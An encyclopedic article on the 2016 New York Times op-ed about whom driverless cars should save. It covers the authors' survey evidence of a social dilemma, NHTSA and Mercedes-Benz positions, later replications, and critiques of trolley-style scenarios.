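# "Whose Life Should Your Car Save?": the 2016 New York Times op-ed on driverless cars by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan

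## What the op-ed argued and how it came to be written

*Whose Life Should Your Car Save?* is an opinion article about the ethics of driverless cars by the psychologists Bonnefon and Shariff and the computer scientist Rahwan. The New York Times ran it in its Sunday opinion section, dated 6 November 2016. The three wrote it to explain to a general audience their survey finding that people approve of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but do not want to buy one.

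In an autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, software makes the decisions a driver would make. Such a car might be carrying one passenger along a narrow road with a wall on one side when ten people step out in front of it, too close for it to stop in time. It can either keep going and kill the pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

Philosophers know this kind of case from a thought experiment called the trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander must choose whether to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The car version adds a commercial complication because the person who might be sacrificed may also be the customer.

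The op-ed compares two ways of programming a driverless car. A utilitarian car minimises total casualties, even if its own passengers die, so in the example it hits the wall. A self-protective car protects its passengers no matter how many others are harmed, so it drives into the ten people.

### From preprint to op-ed

Shariff and Rahwan first met properly in a driverless vehicle, as Lester recounts in *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*. Rahwan, a professor of computing and information science at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, wanted to bring ideas from psychology into machine learning, but few psychologists worked in the country. He sent an unsolicited email to Shariff, who was teaching psychology at New York University's campus in the same city. In November 2012 the two rode through Masdar City in a small pod with no steering wheel or brakes,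 and Shariff filmed the entire ride. The pods followed magnetised paths and made almost no decisions.

In 2016 Rahwan was at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Shariff was at the University of Oregon, and Bonnefon was a research psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics. The University of British Columbia, in *Dr. Azim Shariff joins UBC as the Canada 150 Research Chair*, describes Shariff as a social psychologist who studies how morality relates to religion, cultural attitudes and economics. Bonnefon later wrote a book about machine morality, *The car that knew too much* (2021).

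The three released their findings in October 2015 as a preprint, a paper that researchers post before a journal publishes it. MIT Technology Review covered it on 22 October in *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015). The journal Science published the paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, on 24 June 2016. It was based on six online surveys of United States residents. According to a news passage that Shariff's department reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Prof Azim Shariff's work on driverless cars in Science and the NYT* (2016), the surveys ran from June to November 2015, so the preprint came out before the last survey closed.

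That passage came from the Times's own coverage. *Should Your Driverless Car Hit a Pedestrian to Save Your Life?*, published the same week, reported that people really want to ride in a car that "puts its passengers first". Some Times readers had therefore seen the finding more than four months before Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan wrote about it there.

The op-ed was online a day before its print date. Ellims (2016) shared its web address early in the afternoon of Saturday 5 November, Central European Time, in *Moral delemas and self driving cars*, an email to a system safety mailing list. Ellims also pointed out that the article linked to the Moral Machine, the authors' website, where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare in imagined crashes. The site had opened that June, and the researchers were using it to gather data from the public on a large scale, so readers who followed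 the link could take part.

### The argument

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan begin by saying that driverless cars promise more efficient transport, public safety and personal well-being. They grant that manufacturers still have technical problems to overcome, but argue that there is also an ethical dilemma, which somebody has to solve before people will be comfortable trusting their lives to these cars. The briefly stated promise of safety is important to the argument, because public reluctance to use driverless cars would lead to more deaths only if the cars were safer than human drivers.

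Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan next claim that some situations force a choice. They ask the reader to imagine a car that must "either run off the road or plow through a large crowd of people", and ask whose risk its algorithm should aim to minimise. Human drivers face such moments too, but they react in a split second. The authors discussed this difference a year later in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, where they wrote that nobody can expect a driver in an emergency to follow a principle worked out in an armchair. A manufacturer has time to deliberate, and the authors argued that it therefore had a responsibility to do so.

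The crowd example is extreme. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan concede in a parenthesis in the op-ed that their survey stories offered stark choices between saving one group and killing another, but they maintain that the same trade-offs hold when the risks come in degrees. The Science paper, in a passage the Times quoted in June, describes a milder case. A driverless car could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, and its passenger would be more likely than the rider to survive the crash. Nobody is certain to die, but the software still has to shift danger from one person to another, and any rule for doing that gives some weight to each person's safety. The op-ed's critics have said a good deal about how often such cases occur in real traffic.

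Third, the op-ed reports that a large majority of survey respondents called the utilitarian car more ethical and said they would like to see that type on the road. But most also said they would refuse to buy one, and strongly preferred to buy the self-protective car.

This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. For example, suppose a town has ten of these emergencies a year, in each of which the car can save either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and everyone in town spends some time in cars and some on foot.

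| Cars in the town | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All utilitarian | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All self-protective | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Everyone is safer in the first town, but any one resident can be safer still by buying a self-protective car. This removes their own risk as a passenger and doesn't change the risk they face from other people's cars when they are on foot. Everyone can reason the same way, so the number of deaths drifts up towards fifty, though nobody wanted that.

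The last step, from this pattern to the claim about trust, is less secure. If buyers want self-protective cars, manufacturers could simply sell them, and passengers would have no reason to fear their cars or delay buying them. In the 2017 commentary, Shariff and colleagues argue that a self-protective strategy risks public outrage, while a utilitarian one may scare consumers away. They also think regulators are unlikely to accept the strictest self-protective rule, under which a car would never harm its passengers, however small the danger to them and however large the danger to others. Buyers would then know that their own car might one day harm them. This completes the argument, but it relies on a forecast of how regulators and the public will react, which is different evidence from a survey of people's preferences. In the Science paper, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan go further and warn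 that requiring utilitarian cars could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

### What the road safety agency had written

The op-ed cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, to support its claim that cars may face such choices. According to the op-ed, the agency has noted that a car may have to weigh danger to its occupants against danger to pedestrians, who may be more numerous.

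The agency had already raised the general issue by then. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016) announced a federal policy on automated vehicles on 20 September, less than seven weeks before the op-ed. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* has a short section headed "Ethical Considerations", which notes that most drivers' aims of safety, mobility and legality usually fit together but sometimes conflict. For example, when a double-parked car blocks the lane, the only way past is to cross a double yellow line, which is illegal and risks meeting oncoming traffic. The section also discusses conflicts within safety itself, where protecting one person may be possible only at another's expense.

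Its example of such a conflict, however, is between the occupants of two cars, with no crowd of pedestrians. If Bonnefon and his co-authors had this passage in mind, they changed the case, and the change affects how people are likely to judge it. Two cars may well carry similar numbers of people, all protected by a vehicle's body. Pedestrians in a crowd have no such protection, and their number strongly inclines people towards sacrificing the passenger.

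The agency's text supports the op-ed more strongly on another point than the example does. NHTSA warned that engineers may build in an ethical rule without intending one. A car programmed only to brake and stay in its lane has no code about the worth of lives, but in the case of the wall and the ten pedestrians it kills the ten. The agency therefore wanted manufacturers to make these judgments "consciously and intentionally". It asked them to develop the algorithms transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users, and to reach broadly acceptable solutions. It applied this guidance even to cars that steer and control their speed under a human driver's constant supervision.

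NHTSA did not say whom a car should save. The section was guidance on what manufacturers "should" do, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Vision for Safety* soon replaced the whole policy.

### Mercedes-Benz answers the question, then takes the answer back

In October 2016, a month before the op-ed, Mercedes-Benz appeared to settle the question for its own cars. Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for the company's driver assistance systems and active safety, told the journalist Michael Taylor at the Paris motor show that if one person can certainly be saved, the car should save that person. "Save the one in the car," he said. Taylor (2016) published the interview as *Save the driver, says Benz* on an Australian motoring site on 5 October.

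The American magazine Car and Driver published the story on 7 October, and other outlets picked it up. *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016), from the Boston broadcaster WGBH, repeated Taylor's remark that carmakers had until then avoided talking about who lives and who dies.

Von Hugo's argument, as quoted, was narrower than the headlines and rested on uncertainty. A car could sacrifice itself to spare people outside, but crashes are complex and nobody knows what will happen to those people afterwards, "so you save the ones you know you can save". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found this more broadly compelling than an appeal to what sells. The argument depends on what a car's software can predict, and it would no longer favour passengers if the software could be equally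 confident of saving the pedestrians. Taylor's article extended the choice to one passenger against ten pedestrians in its own words, not in a quotation from von Hugo. Von Hugo also expected the question to become less important, saying that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

By 20 October the company had disowned the remarks. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the full statement from Daimler, the parent company. Daimler said that a statement on the topic had "been quoted incorrectly", and that neither programmers nor machines are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives". It added that deciding in favour of one person and against another is illegal in Germany, and that the company had never decided in favour of occupants.

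It is hard to settle whether Car and Driver misquoted von Hugo. A Mercedes spokesman told Jalopnik that some of von Hugo's words were missing, but the statement offers no corrected version. Car and Driver told Jalopnik it had heard of no complaint. The same key lines appear in the Australian article, but this proves little because Taylor reported both.

Mercedes's retreat is easier to understand than the quotation because, as Jalopnik explained, a carmaker loses with either answer. If Mercedes puts occupants first, it sounds monstrous, especially as a luxury brand, because the public pictures rich people's cars running down people who could never afford one. That hurts its reputation, but among people who will never be its customers. If it puts pedestrians first, it loses customers, because it is telling potential buyers that the car might kill them to save strangers.

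Daimler declined to rank anyone and instead promised a driving style that avoids dilemmas altogether. The following year, the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School noted that this position matched new German government guidelines on automated driving. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission that drew up the guidelines, has the headline quotation "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

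Careful driving should make emergencies rarer, but as Motor Authority observed of the Mercedes plan, it does not settle what the car should do when a crash is unavoidable. In those cases, as NHTSA warned, the car's programming will still determine what it does. Daimler called for a broad international discussion of such cases and promised to build whatever the law required and society found acceptable. But if the three researchers were right, the same people would find one kind of car acceptable as citizens and another as buyers.

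## The surveys behind it, and the claim that regulation could delay safer cars

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) recruited 1,928 people for the six surveys in their Science paper through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant earned 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene the participant had just read, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample.

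*Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*, a 2015 preprint by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, includes the wording of their early scenarios. A typical one is the case of the ten pedestrians, with "you" as the only passenger and a barrier instead of the wall. The scenarios include no probabilities and don't mention how much safer the car might be than an ordinary one in everyday driving.

### Approval of the sacrifice

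In study one, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants then rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median was 85. Fewer people, 67 per cent, expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise casualties. If anything, participants thought real cars would protect their passengers too much.

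In study two, the researchers asked 451 people about cases in which sacrificing the passenger would save between one and a hundred pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, and participants strongly preferred the sacrifice once it would save five or more.

The low figure for the one-for-one case may be largely due to how the researchers presented it. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed American participants two pictures in the style of the Moral Machine, one with a dead passenger and one with a dead pedestrian, and had them click on the better outcome while a timer ran. Most chose to kill the passenger. Even among people told to imagine themselves as the passenger, only 32 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian.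 In Germany, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) likewise reported a "surprisingly high willingness" to sacrifice oneself. Studies other than the Science surveys therefore also find approval of the sacrifice, but the level of approval varies between them.

### What people said they would buy

The gap between approving and buying first appears in study three, which had 259 participants. Some imagined riding alone, some with a co-worker and some with a family member. Picturing a relative in the car made people rate the sacrifice as less moral, although the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. They also rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for the utilitarian car, which would kill them and their relative, and 50 for the self-protective car.

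Whether people imagined riding with a relative seems to matter a great deal. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the published chart as showing that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the utilitarian car.

In study four, Bonnefon and colleagues gave 267 people 100 points to divide between different ways of programming a car. People did this three times, judging how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars having it, and how likely they would be to buy a car with it. A car that always swerved, killing its passenger to save ten people, received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of purchase. When the swerving car would kill a bystander instead of its passenger to save ten people, it scored well on all three questions, including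 likelihood of purchase.

In the preprint's version of this task, participants had three programs to choose from: always stay, always swerve, or pick at random. An even split gives each about 33 points, so a score of 33 indicates indifference. Bonnefon and colleagues wrote in the preprint that prospective buyers "were split" between the three. In the caption for the result, they wrote that people were willing to buy cars that would swerve into a wall, though with a bias towards saving themselves.

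Thirteen months later, in The New York Times, the same authors wrote that people "refused to buy the car they found to be more ethical". The data don't support a claim that strong. Nobody had offered the participants a car, and the purchase results in the paper are slider ratings and point shares, not counts of people who would or wouldn't buy. A median of 19 means that at least half of the participants placed themselves at 19 or lower on a scale whose units have no agreed meaning, not that 19 per cent would buy the car or that 81 per cent would refuse. The authors could fairly have said that most participants, when picturing a relative beside them, thought themselves unlikely to buy the utilitarian car, but the participants weren't enthusiastic about the self-protective car either.

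### Whether the law should require it

If buyers won't choose the utilitarian car, a government could require it. In study five, 376 people considered either a human driver or a car's software that could sacrifice the person inside to save one or ten pedestrians. They judged the sacrifice about equally moral whether the driver or the software made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for software than for human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when software would save ten people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of 33 to 46.

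In the preprint's analysis of a survey with the same design, the greater tolerance for laws about software was clear when participants pictured somebody else in the car, but the difference was not statistically significant when they pictured themselves.

The numbers behind the warning about delay come from study six, in which researchers asked 393 people to imagine riding alone, with a family member or with their own child in a car that could sacrifice its passengers to minimise casualties. Participants rated whether the government had a duty to require this, and whether they would consider buying a driverless car with and without such a rule. Even those who imagined that only they would die to save ten pedestrians rated the government's duty below the midpoint on average. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the rule and 21 with it.

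The fall in ratings from 59 to 21 shows that the idea of the rule put people off considerably. It isn't a forecast that sales would drop by 38 percentage points, or by two thirds.

### Lives saved by the rule against lives lost to delay

The argument that regulation could lead to more deaths comes from the Science paper. Regulation is the usual solution to a social dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues compare it to compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren, which some parents oppose because they want to minimise the perceived risk to their own child, even though this increases the risk to other people's children. But they see two problems with regulating driverless cars this way. Most people seem to disapprove of such regulation, and, more seriously, it might make them put off buying a driverless car. They would keep driving ordinary cars in the meantime, and the deaths from those could outnumber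 the lives that the regulation saves.

The paper does not quantify this comparison. Suppose that full adoption of driverless cars would save L lives a year, that the rule delays adoption by d years, and that the rule saves r extra lives a year once the cars are on the road. During the delay, L × d people die who would have been saved without the rule. The rule then takes L × d / r years to save as many lives as were lost to the delay.

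With invented numbers, let full adoption save 20,000 lives a year and the rule save 50 more. A one-year delay then costs 20,000 lives, and the rule needs 400 years to make them up. Other invented cases come out quite differently:

| Invented case | Lives lost to delay | Extra lives saved each year by the rule | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption slips by one year | 20,000 | 50 | 400 |
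| The delay costs only a tenth as many lives | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Adoption slips by one year, but such crashes are common | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Nobody waits | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The argument is therefore strong if these crashes are rare and the delay is real. Bonnefon and colleagues allow that such situations may be "exceedingly rare", which would make the rule's benefit small. But rarity also weakens the buyer's reason to wait. If the rule changes the outcome of only a few dozen crashes a year across a whole country, it adds almost nothing to any one passenger's risk, while the car itself removes a far larger risk. The paper cites an estimate that driverless cars could prevent up to 90 per cent of accidents. Bonnefon and colleagues answer that these crashes are so emotionally vivid that people will give them disproportionate weight. That may well be right, but then the delay comes from a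 fear out of proportion to the danger, and better information might reduce it.

The comparison also leaves out some possibilities. A government could impose the rule only once driverless cars were common, when there would be much less adoption left to delay. And a market full of self-protective cars could provoke the public outrage the authors warn about elsewhere in the paper, and that outrage might slow adoption too.

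Some researchers have taken the argument further than Bonnefon and colleagues, who only ask carmakers and regulators to look for ways around the obstacles. According to *All things equal*, a 2025 qualitative study of experts on autonomous vehicles, these researchers hold that programming cars to put their occupants first would protect more people overall, because more of the cars would sell.

### From a slider to a showroom

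The delay argument holds only if people behave roughly as they said they would, and there are good reasons to doubt this. In 2015 none of the participants could buy a fully driverless car, and the questions about buying one followed a story in which the car might kill them. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urges caution about early conclusions from surveys of this kind, which might not reflect the real situation.

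Evidence from Japan shows that a stated intention to buy a driverless car can be a poor guide to demand. *Consumer Demand for Fully Automated Driving Technology* (Shin and Managi, 2017) used a large survey from 2015 in which 47 per cent of respondents expressed some intention to buy a fully automated car. But in *Demand for automated driving technology*, a column on Japanese consumers, Managi noted that people were willing to pay less than the technology would probably add to the price. *Autonomous vehicles* (Morita and Managi, 2020) reached a similar result using choice experiments, in which people choose between products with different features and prices. It found that Japanese consumers would pay too little for driverless cars to win a meaningful share of the market.

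This matters for the delay argument because a rule can only deter people who would otherwise have bought a driverless car. If price or more ordinary worries already keep most people away, a rule about rare crashes changes less than the fall from 59 to 21 suggests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and ten European Union countries in which about half of respondents felt uncomfortable riding in driverless cars or driving alongside them. The main reasons were reluctance to give up control and doubts about reliability.

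The sample is a smaller problem. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the American population. In the preprint's surveys the median age was about 30, and younger people and men were keener on driverless cars, so the researchers adjusted their analyses for age and sex. A skewed sample can easily distort a measure of support, such as the 76 per cent, but it is less likely to create a gap between two answers that the same person gives a minute apart.

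The authors wrote that the gap in study six reflected public feeling at the start of a new issue and was "not guaranteed to persist". One American study in the 2025 review found that people with earlier experience of automated vehicles were more likely to accept them. This is encouraging for the cars in general, but enthusiasts may be the first to try them, and people who accept driverless cars may still reject one that might sacrifice them.

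### Later surveys of the gap

In the largest repetition, *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), Morita and Managi put the questions from study three to 14,829 people in Japan, but changed the scenario so that the car would plunge off a bridge instead of hitting a barrier. On average, respondents rated the morality of the sacrifice at 59.4 out of 100, and their likelihood of buying at 38.8 for the utilitarian car and 41.9 for the self-protective one. That gap is much narrower than the one between the American medians of 19 and 50, although the Americans were picturing a relative in the car. Of the Japanese respondents, 36.7 per cent rated the self-protective car higher, 32.3 per cent rated the utilitarian one higher, and the rest rated them equally.

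Among people in their data who leaned towards the sacrifice as the more moral act and preferred one car to the other, 3,952 preferred the utilitarian car and 2,489 the self-protective one. So roughly four in ten wanted the car that went against their own moral judgment. That is enough to create a social dilemma, but most people in this group preferred the car that matched their judgment.

Morita and Managi asked people how far accidents would rise or fall if every car in the country drove itself. Those who were confident that accidents would fall rated the sacrifice as more moral than sceptics did, yet leaned further towards buying the self-protective car. This runs against a 2017 suggestion by Shariff and colleagues that stressing the overall reduction in risk might help overcome the dilemma. One explanation Morita and Managi offer is that people who trust the technology also trust the car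 to carry out the sacrifice. But their survey compares different people at one time, so it can't show what would happen as the same people came to trust the cars.

In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) asked 460 people in China yes-or-no questions. About 56 per cent would design a utilitarian car and 44 per cent would buy one. Only 42 per cent would buy the self-protective car, so people who rejected one car didn't necessarily want the other. By far the most popular option, which 77 per cent said they would buy, was a hybrid that protects its owner against pedestrians but saves the larger number when the choice is only between pedestrians. When the owner's life is at stake, the hybrid does exactly what the self-protective car does, yet nearly twice as many people would buy it. This suggests that they were responding to the description as well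 as to what the car would do to them.

A 2023 online study by Joo and Kim, described in the 2025 review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles*, repeats the original pattern more closely. Participants rated utilitarian programming as more ethical and better for society, but they were more willing to use cars with "selfish" programming, and even to pay extra for them.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025, revised February 2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues put similar questions to language models. Before any further training, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself. The researchers then trained one version to pursue its own interest and another to weigh that interest against what would be right if everyone did the same. Both versions' answers endorsed saving more lives, but the self-interested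 version's answers showed less willingness to buy a utilitarian car when family members were at risk. This fits the idea that ordinary self-interest is enough to produce the gap, but it isn't evidence of how many human buyers would act that way.

The most direct challenge to the original finding came from Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017). In a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, they objected that scenarios asking people to imagine themselves as the passenger show them only half of their situation, because anyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian.

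Three of these researchers, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, later tested the idea in experiments with 300 people each, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They gave some participants the usual scenario and told others that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In the first experiment, participants divided an imaginary £50,000 between a utilitarian car that would swerve and a self-protective car that would stay on course. People who saw themselves only as the passenger put about £10,000 more on the self-protective car, while those who could be either put about £30,000 more on the utilitarian one. The second experiment had similar results. In the third, people who considered both positions were more willing to buy and ride in the utilitarian car, even when a family member was involved. Martin and colleagues conclude that a utilitarian policy need not delay adoption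 and recommend that carmakers' advertising present both points of view.

The reversal may not carry over to a real purchase. As in the example of the town, a person who fully understands both positions can still gain by choosing the self-protective car. Imagining that you might be anyone in the crash is more like choosing a rule for everybody than choosing a car for yourself. The experiments are therefore more relevant to whether people could come to support a law. Participants in studies five and six were most reluctant to do that, but Martin and colleagues did not ask about a law.

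## Are the dilemmas realistic? Objections, replies and evidence from the road

Nearly all of these surveys describe a car that has to kill somebody. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (autonomous vehicles), Anthony and De Freitas (2019) objected that no evidence shows human drivers ever facing an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no other way out. Sam Anthony had co-founded a technology company, Perceptive Automata, and Julian De Freitas was a doctoral student in psychology at Harvard. They argued that preparing cars for such a choice wouldn't make them safer, because developers already teach cars to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve before they hit anyone. De Freitas and colleagues concluded in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy.

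Some of this criticism applies to the Moral Machine more than to the op-ed. Anthony and De Freitas point out that a car is unlikely to detect a pedestrian's profession, so it makes little sense to ask whether it should spare an executive or a homeless man. But the 2016 surveys mostly varied the number of people in the road, and a car already needs to detect people in the road. The claim about human drivers is harder to assess because crash reports describe what a driver did and seldom what else the driver could have done. Forced choices might therefore leave little trace in the reports even if they happened.

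There are physical reasons to expect few such dilemmas. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to be in a dilemma probably lacks the control to choose between victims. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the least risky response is to brake in a straight line, because tyres have limited grip and any grip a car uses to turn isn't available for braking.

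Even so, always braking in a straight line is the kind of unintended ethical rule that NHTSA warned about, because it determines who is put at risk.

The usual reply to the objection that these dilemmas are rare is that rare events become likely at a large enough scale. The psychologist Joshua Greene made this point in 2016 about millions of cars, and *All things equal* makes it about the billions of miles that people drive each year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so a choice that came up once in a billion miles would still come up about 3,000 times a year. In a plausible example from Keeling, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. Carmakers therefore can't assume such cases away, but the cases may still deserve little engineering time compared with the far more common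 crashes that better sensing or braking would prevent.

### Testing a car's common sense

De Freitas and five co-authors proposed an alternative in 2021, in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*. A driving test covers only a small sample of the situations a new driver will meet, and society presumes that the driver's common sense will cover the rest. De Freitas and colleagues argue that society probably shouldn't presume the same of driverless cars, and that tests should check a car's common sense as well as whether it obeys the rules of the road. They want to keep the diagnostic purpose of the dilemmas, which is to learn from behaviour in a difficult situation, but substantially change the premises. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, a car with common sense would behave in a way that is safe, predictable, reasonable,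 uniform, comfortable and explainable.

Such a test might cover a pedestrian crossing, for example. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford recalls expecting to discuss whose life a car should save, but finding that the meetings were about how it should approach a crosswalk. Suppose somebody is standing near the kerb and might step out. A car that always stops will hold up everyone behind it, while one that keeps its speed could hit the pedestrian if they step out. Between those extremes, driving more slowly reduces the danger to the pedestrian but delays other people more.

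Recent research has moved in this direction. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sets out reasons for everyday driving decisions, such as leaving extra room where something blocks the view. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (August 2026) proposes training cars to behave as a driver with practical wisdom would.

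Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists and a separate group of lay people to judge low-stakes traffic scenes. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. Character had the strongest and most consistent influence, and the ethicists tended to agree about the scenes despite holding different moral theories. That agreement helps anyone designing a common-sense test. The influence of character is harder to apply to a car, because people may forgive a driver who is rushing an injured passenger to hospital, whereas a car has only its goals and a driving style.

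A common-sense test also needs somebody to decide what counts as reasonable. Anthony and De Freitas allow for this when they say developers may teach cars to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars. They accept that this is an ethical choice, but say it matches how people already learn to drive.

### From certain deaths to probable ones

Other critics accept that cars will sometimes face unavoidable crashes but doubt that the trolley problem is a good guide to them. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, published the same week as the op-ed, Nyholm and Smids (2016) identify three differences between the trolley problem and real crashes. Many people plan a car's responses long in advance, while the bystander at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot. The trolley problem also sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great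 deal after a real crash. Finally, the bystander knows exactly who will die, but a car's software has only estimates. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that a car makes a sequence of decisions in changing conditions.

Nyholm and Smids think that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Keeling disagrees. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Facts and predictions supply only the probabilities, and Keeling argues that trolley cases help to work out what the values should be.

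For example, suppose that braking leaves a 20 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian and swerving leaves a 5 per cent chance of killing the passenger. If the passenger's death counts as w times as bad as the pedestrian's, the expected harm is 0.20 for braking and 0.05 × w for swerving. The car should swerve if w is less than 4 and brake if it is more. A utilitarian car is programmed with a w of 1, and a self-protective car with a w so high that it never swerves. Somebody has to choose w no matter how good the car's predictions become.

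The op-ed is therefore right, as far as programming goes, that the same trade-offs hold when risks come in degrees. But the 2016 surveys didn't test whether people feel the same way about a 5 per cent risk of death as about certain death.

Keeling also argues that a thought experiment can be useful without being realistic. No real gas fits the ideal gas law exactly, but we can still learn a lot about real gases from it. Similarly, an invented case can reveal which features of an action matter morally. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person to save the crowd, or brake and let the crowd die. Most people would presumably allow it to brake, so avoiding harm can't be all that matters.

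Keeling uses this example against De Freitas and colleagues, who had called avoiding harm "the main safety goal" for any driver. That isn't quite fair, since a main safety goal need not be the only moral consideration. The example is a stronger objection to the utilitarian car, which would have to ram the motorcyclist. It also shows that people can approve of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians without approving of minimising casualties in every case.

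Nyholm is more conciliatory in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). He argues that the trolley comparison is useful even where it fails, because working out the differences helps clarify what matters in real crashes.

### Dividing risk in ordinary traffic

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan answered the charge of unrealism by moving the dilemma into everyday driving. Their 2019 paper *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* presents the argument to engineers, and *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* gives it at greater length. Every complex manoeuvre slightly changes the chances of harm to passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. A car that moves away from a lorry on its left, for instance, moves closer to a cyclist on its right. The effect on any one journey is tiny, but it will show up in the statistics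 once thousands of cars have driven millions of miles.

Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another whose accidents kill seven. They ask whether buyers would flock to the second car and whether regulators should step in. Many regulators have banned bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because the bars did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether regulators should treat software that shifts risk in the same way any differently.

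A regulator would need more than the ratio, though. If the first car killed 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians, and the second killed 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians over the same distance, the second would have the worse ratio but be safer for both groups.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people want cars to divide such risks. They showed a representative sample of Germans a picture of a driverless car travelling between two other road users and asked them to slide it left or right, in 99 steps. They told participants that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to one side made a crash on that side more likely, and that any crash would kill everyone involved. Driving in the middle gave the lowest overall chance of a crash. The number of people in the neighbouring vehicles varied from one to five, and some participants imagined themselves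 inside the driverless car. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part.

On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a crash more likely overall. Those who imagined riding in the driverless car did much the same as those who imagined it empty, so they accepted a higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. This does not seem to be a misunderstanding, because when Krügel and Uhl later asked 51 participants to find the position that was safest for themselves, the average answer was almost exactly the middle.

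The shift was small. When one of the other two cars held a single person, participants riding in the driverless car moved about two steps further from the fuller one for each extra person in it. They also weren't choosing a car to buy, and the risk they accepted was slight. Still, the result suggests that the gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves may shrink when nobody is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl compare this to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people may be much more willing to do if they think they might survive.

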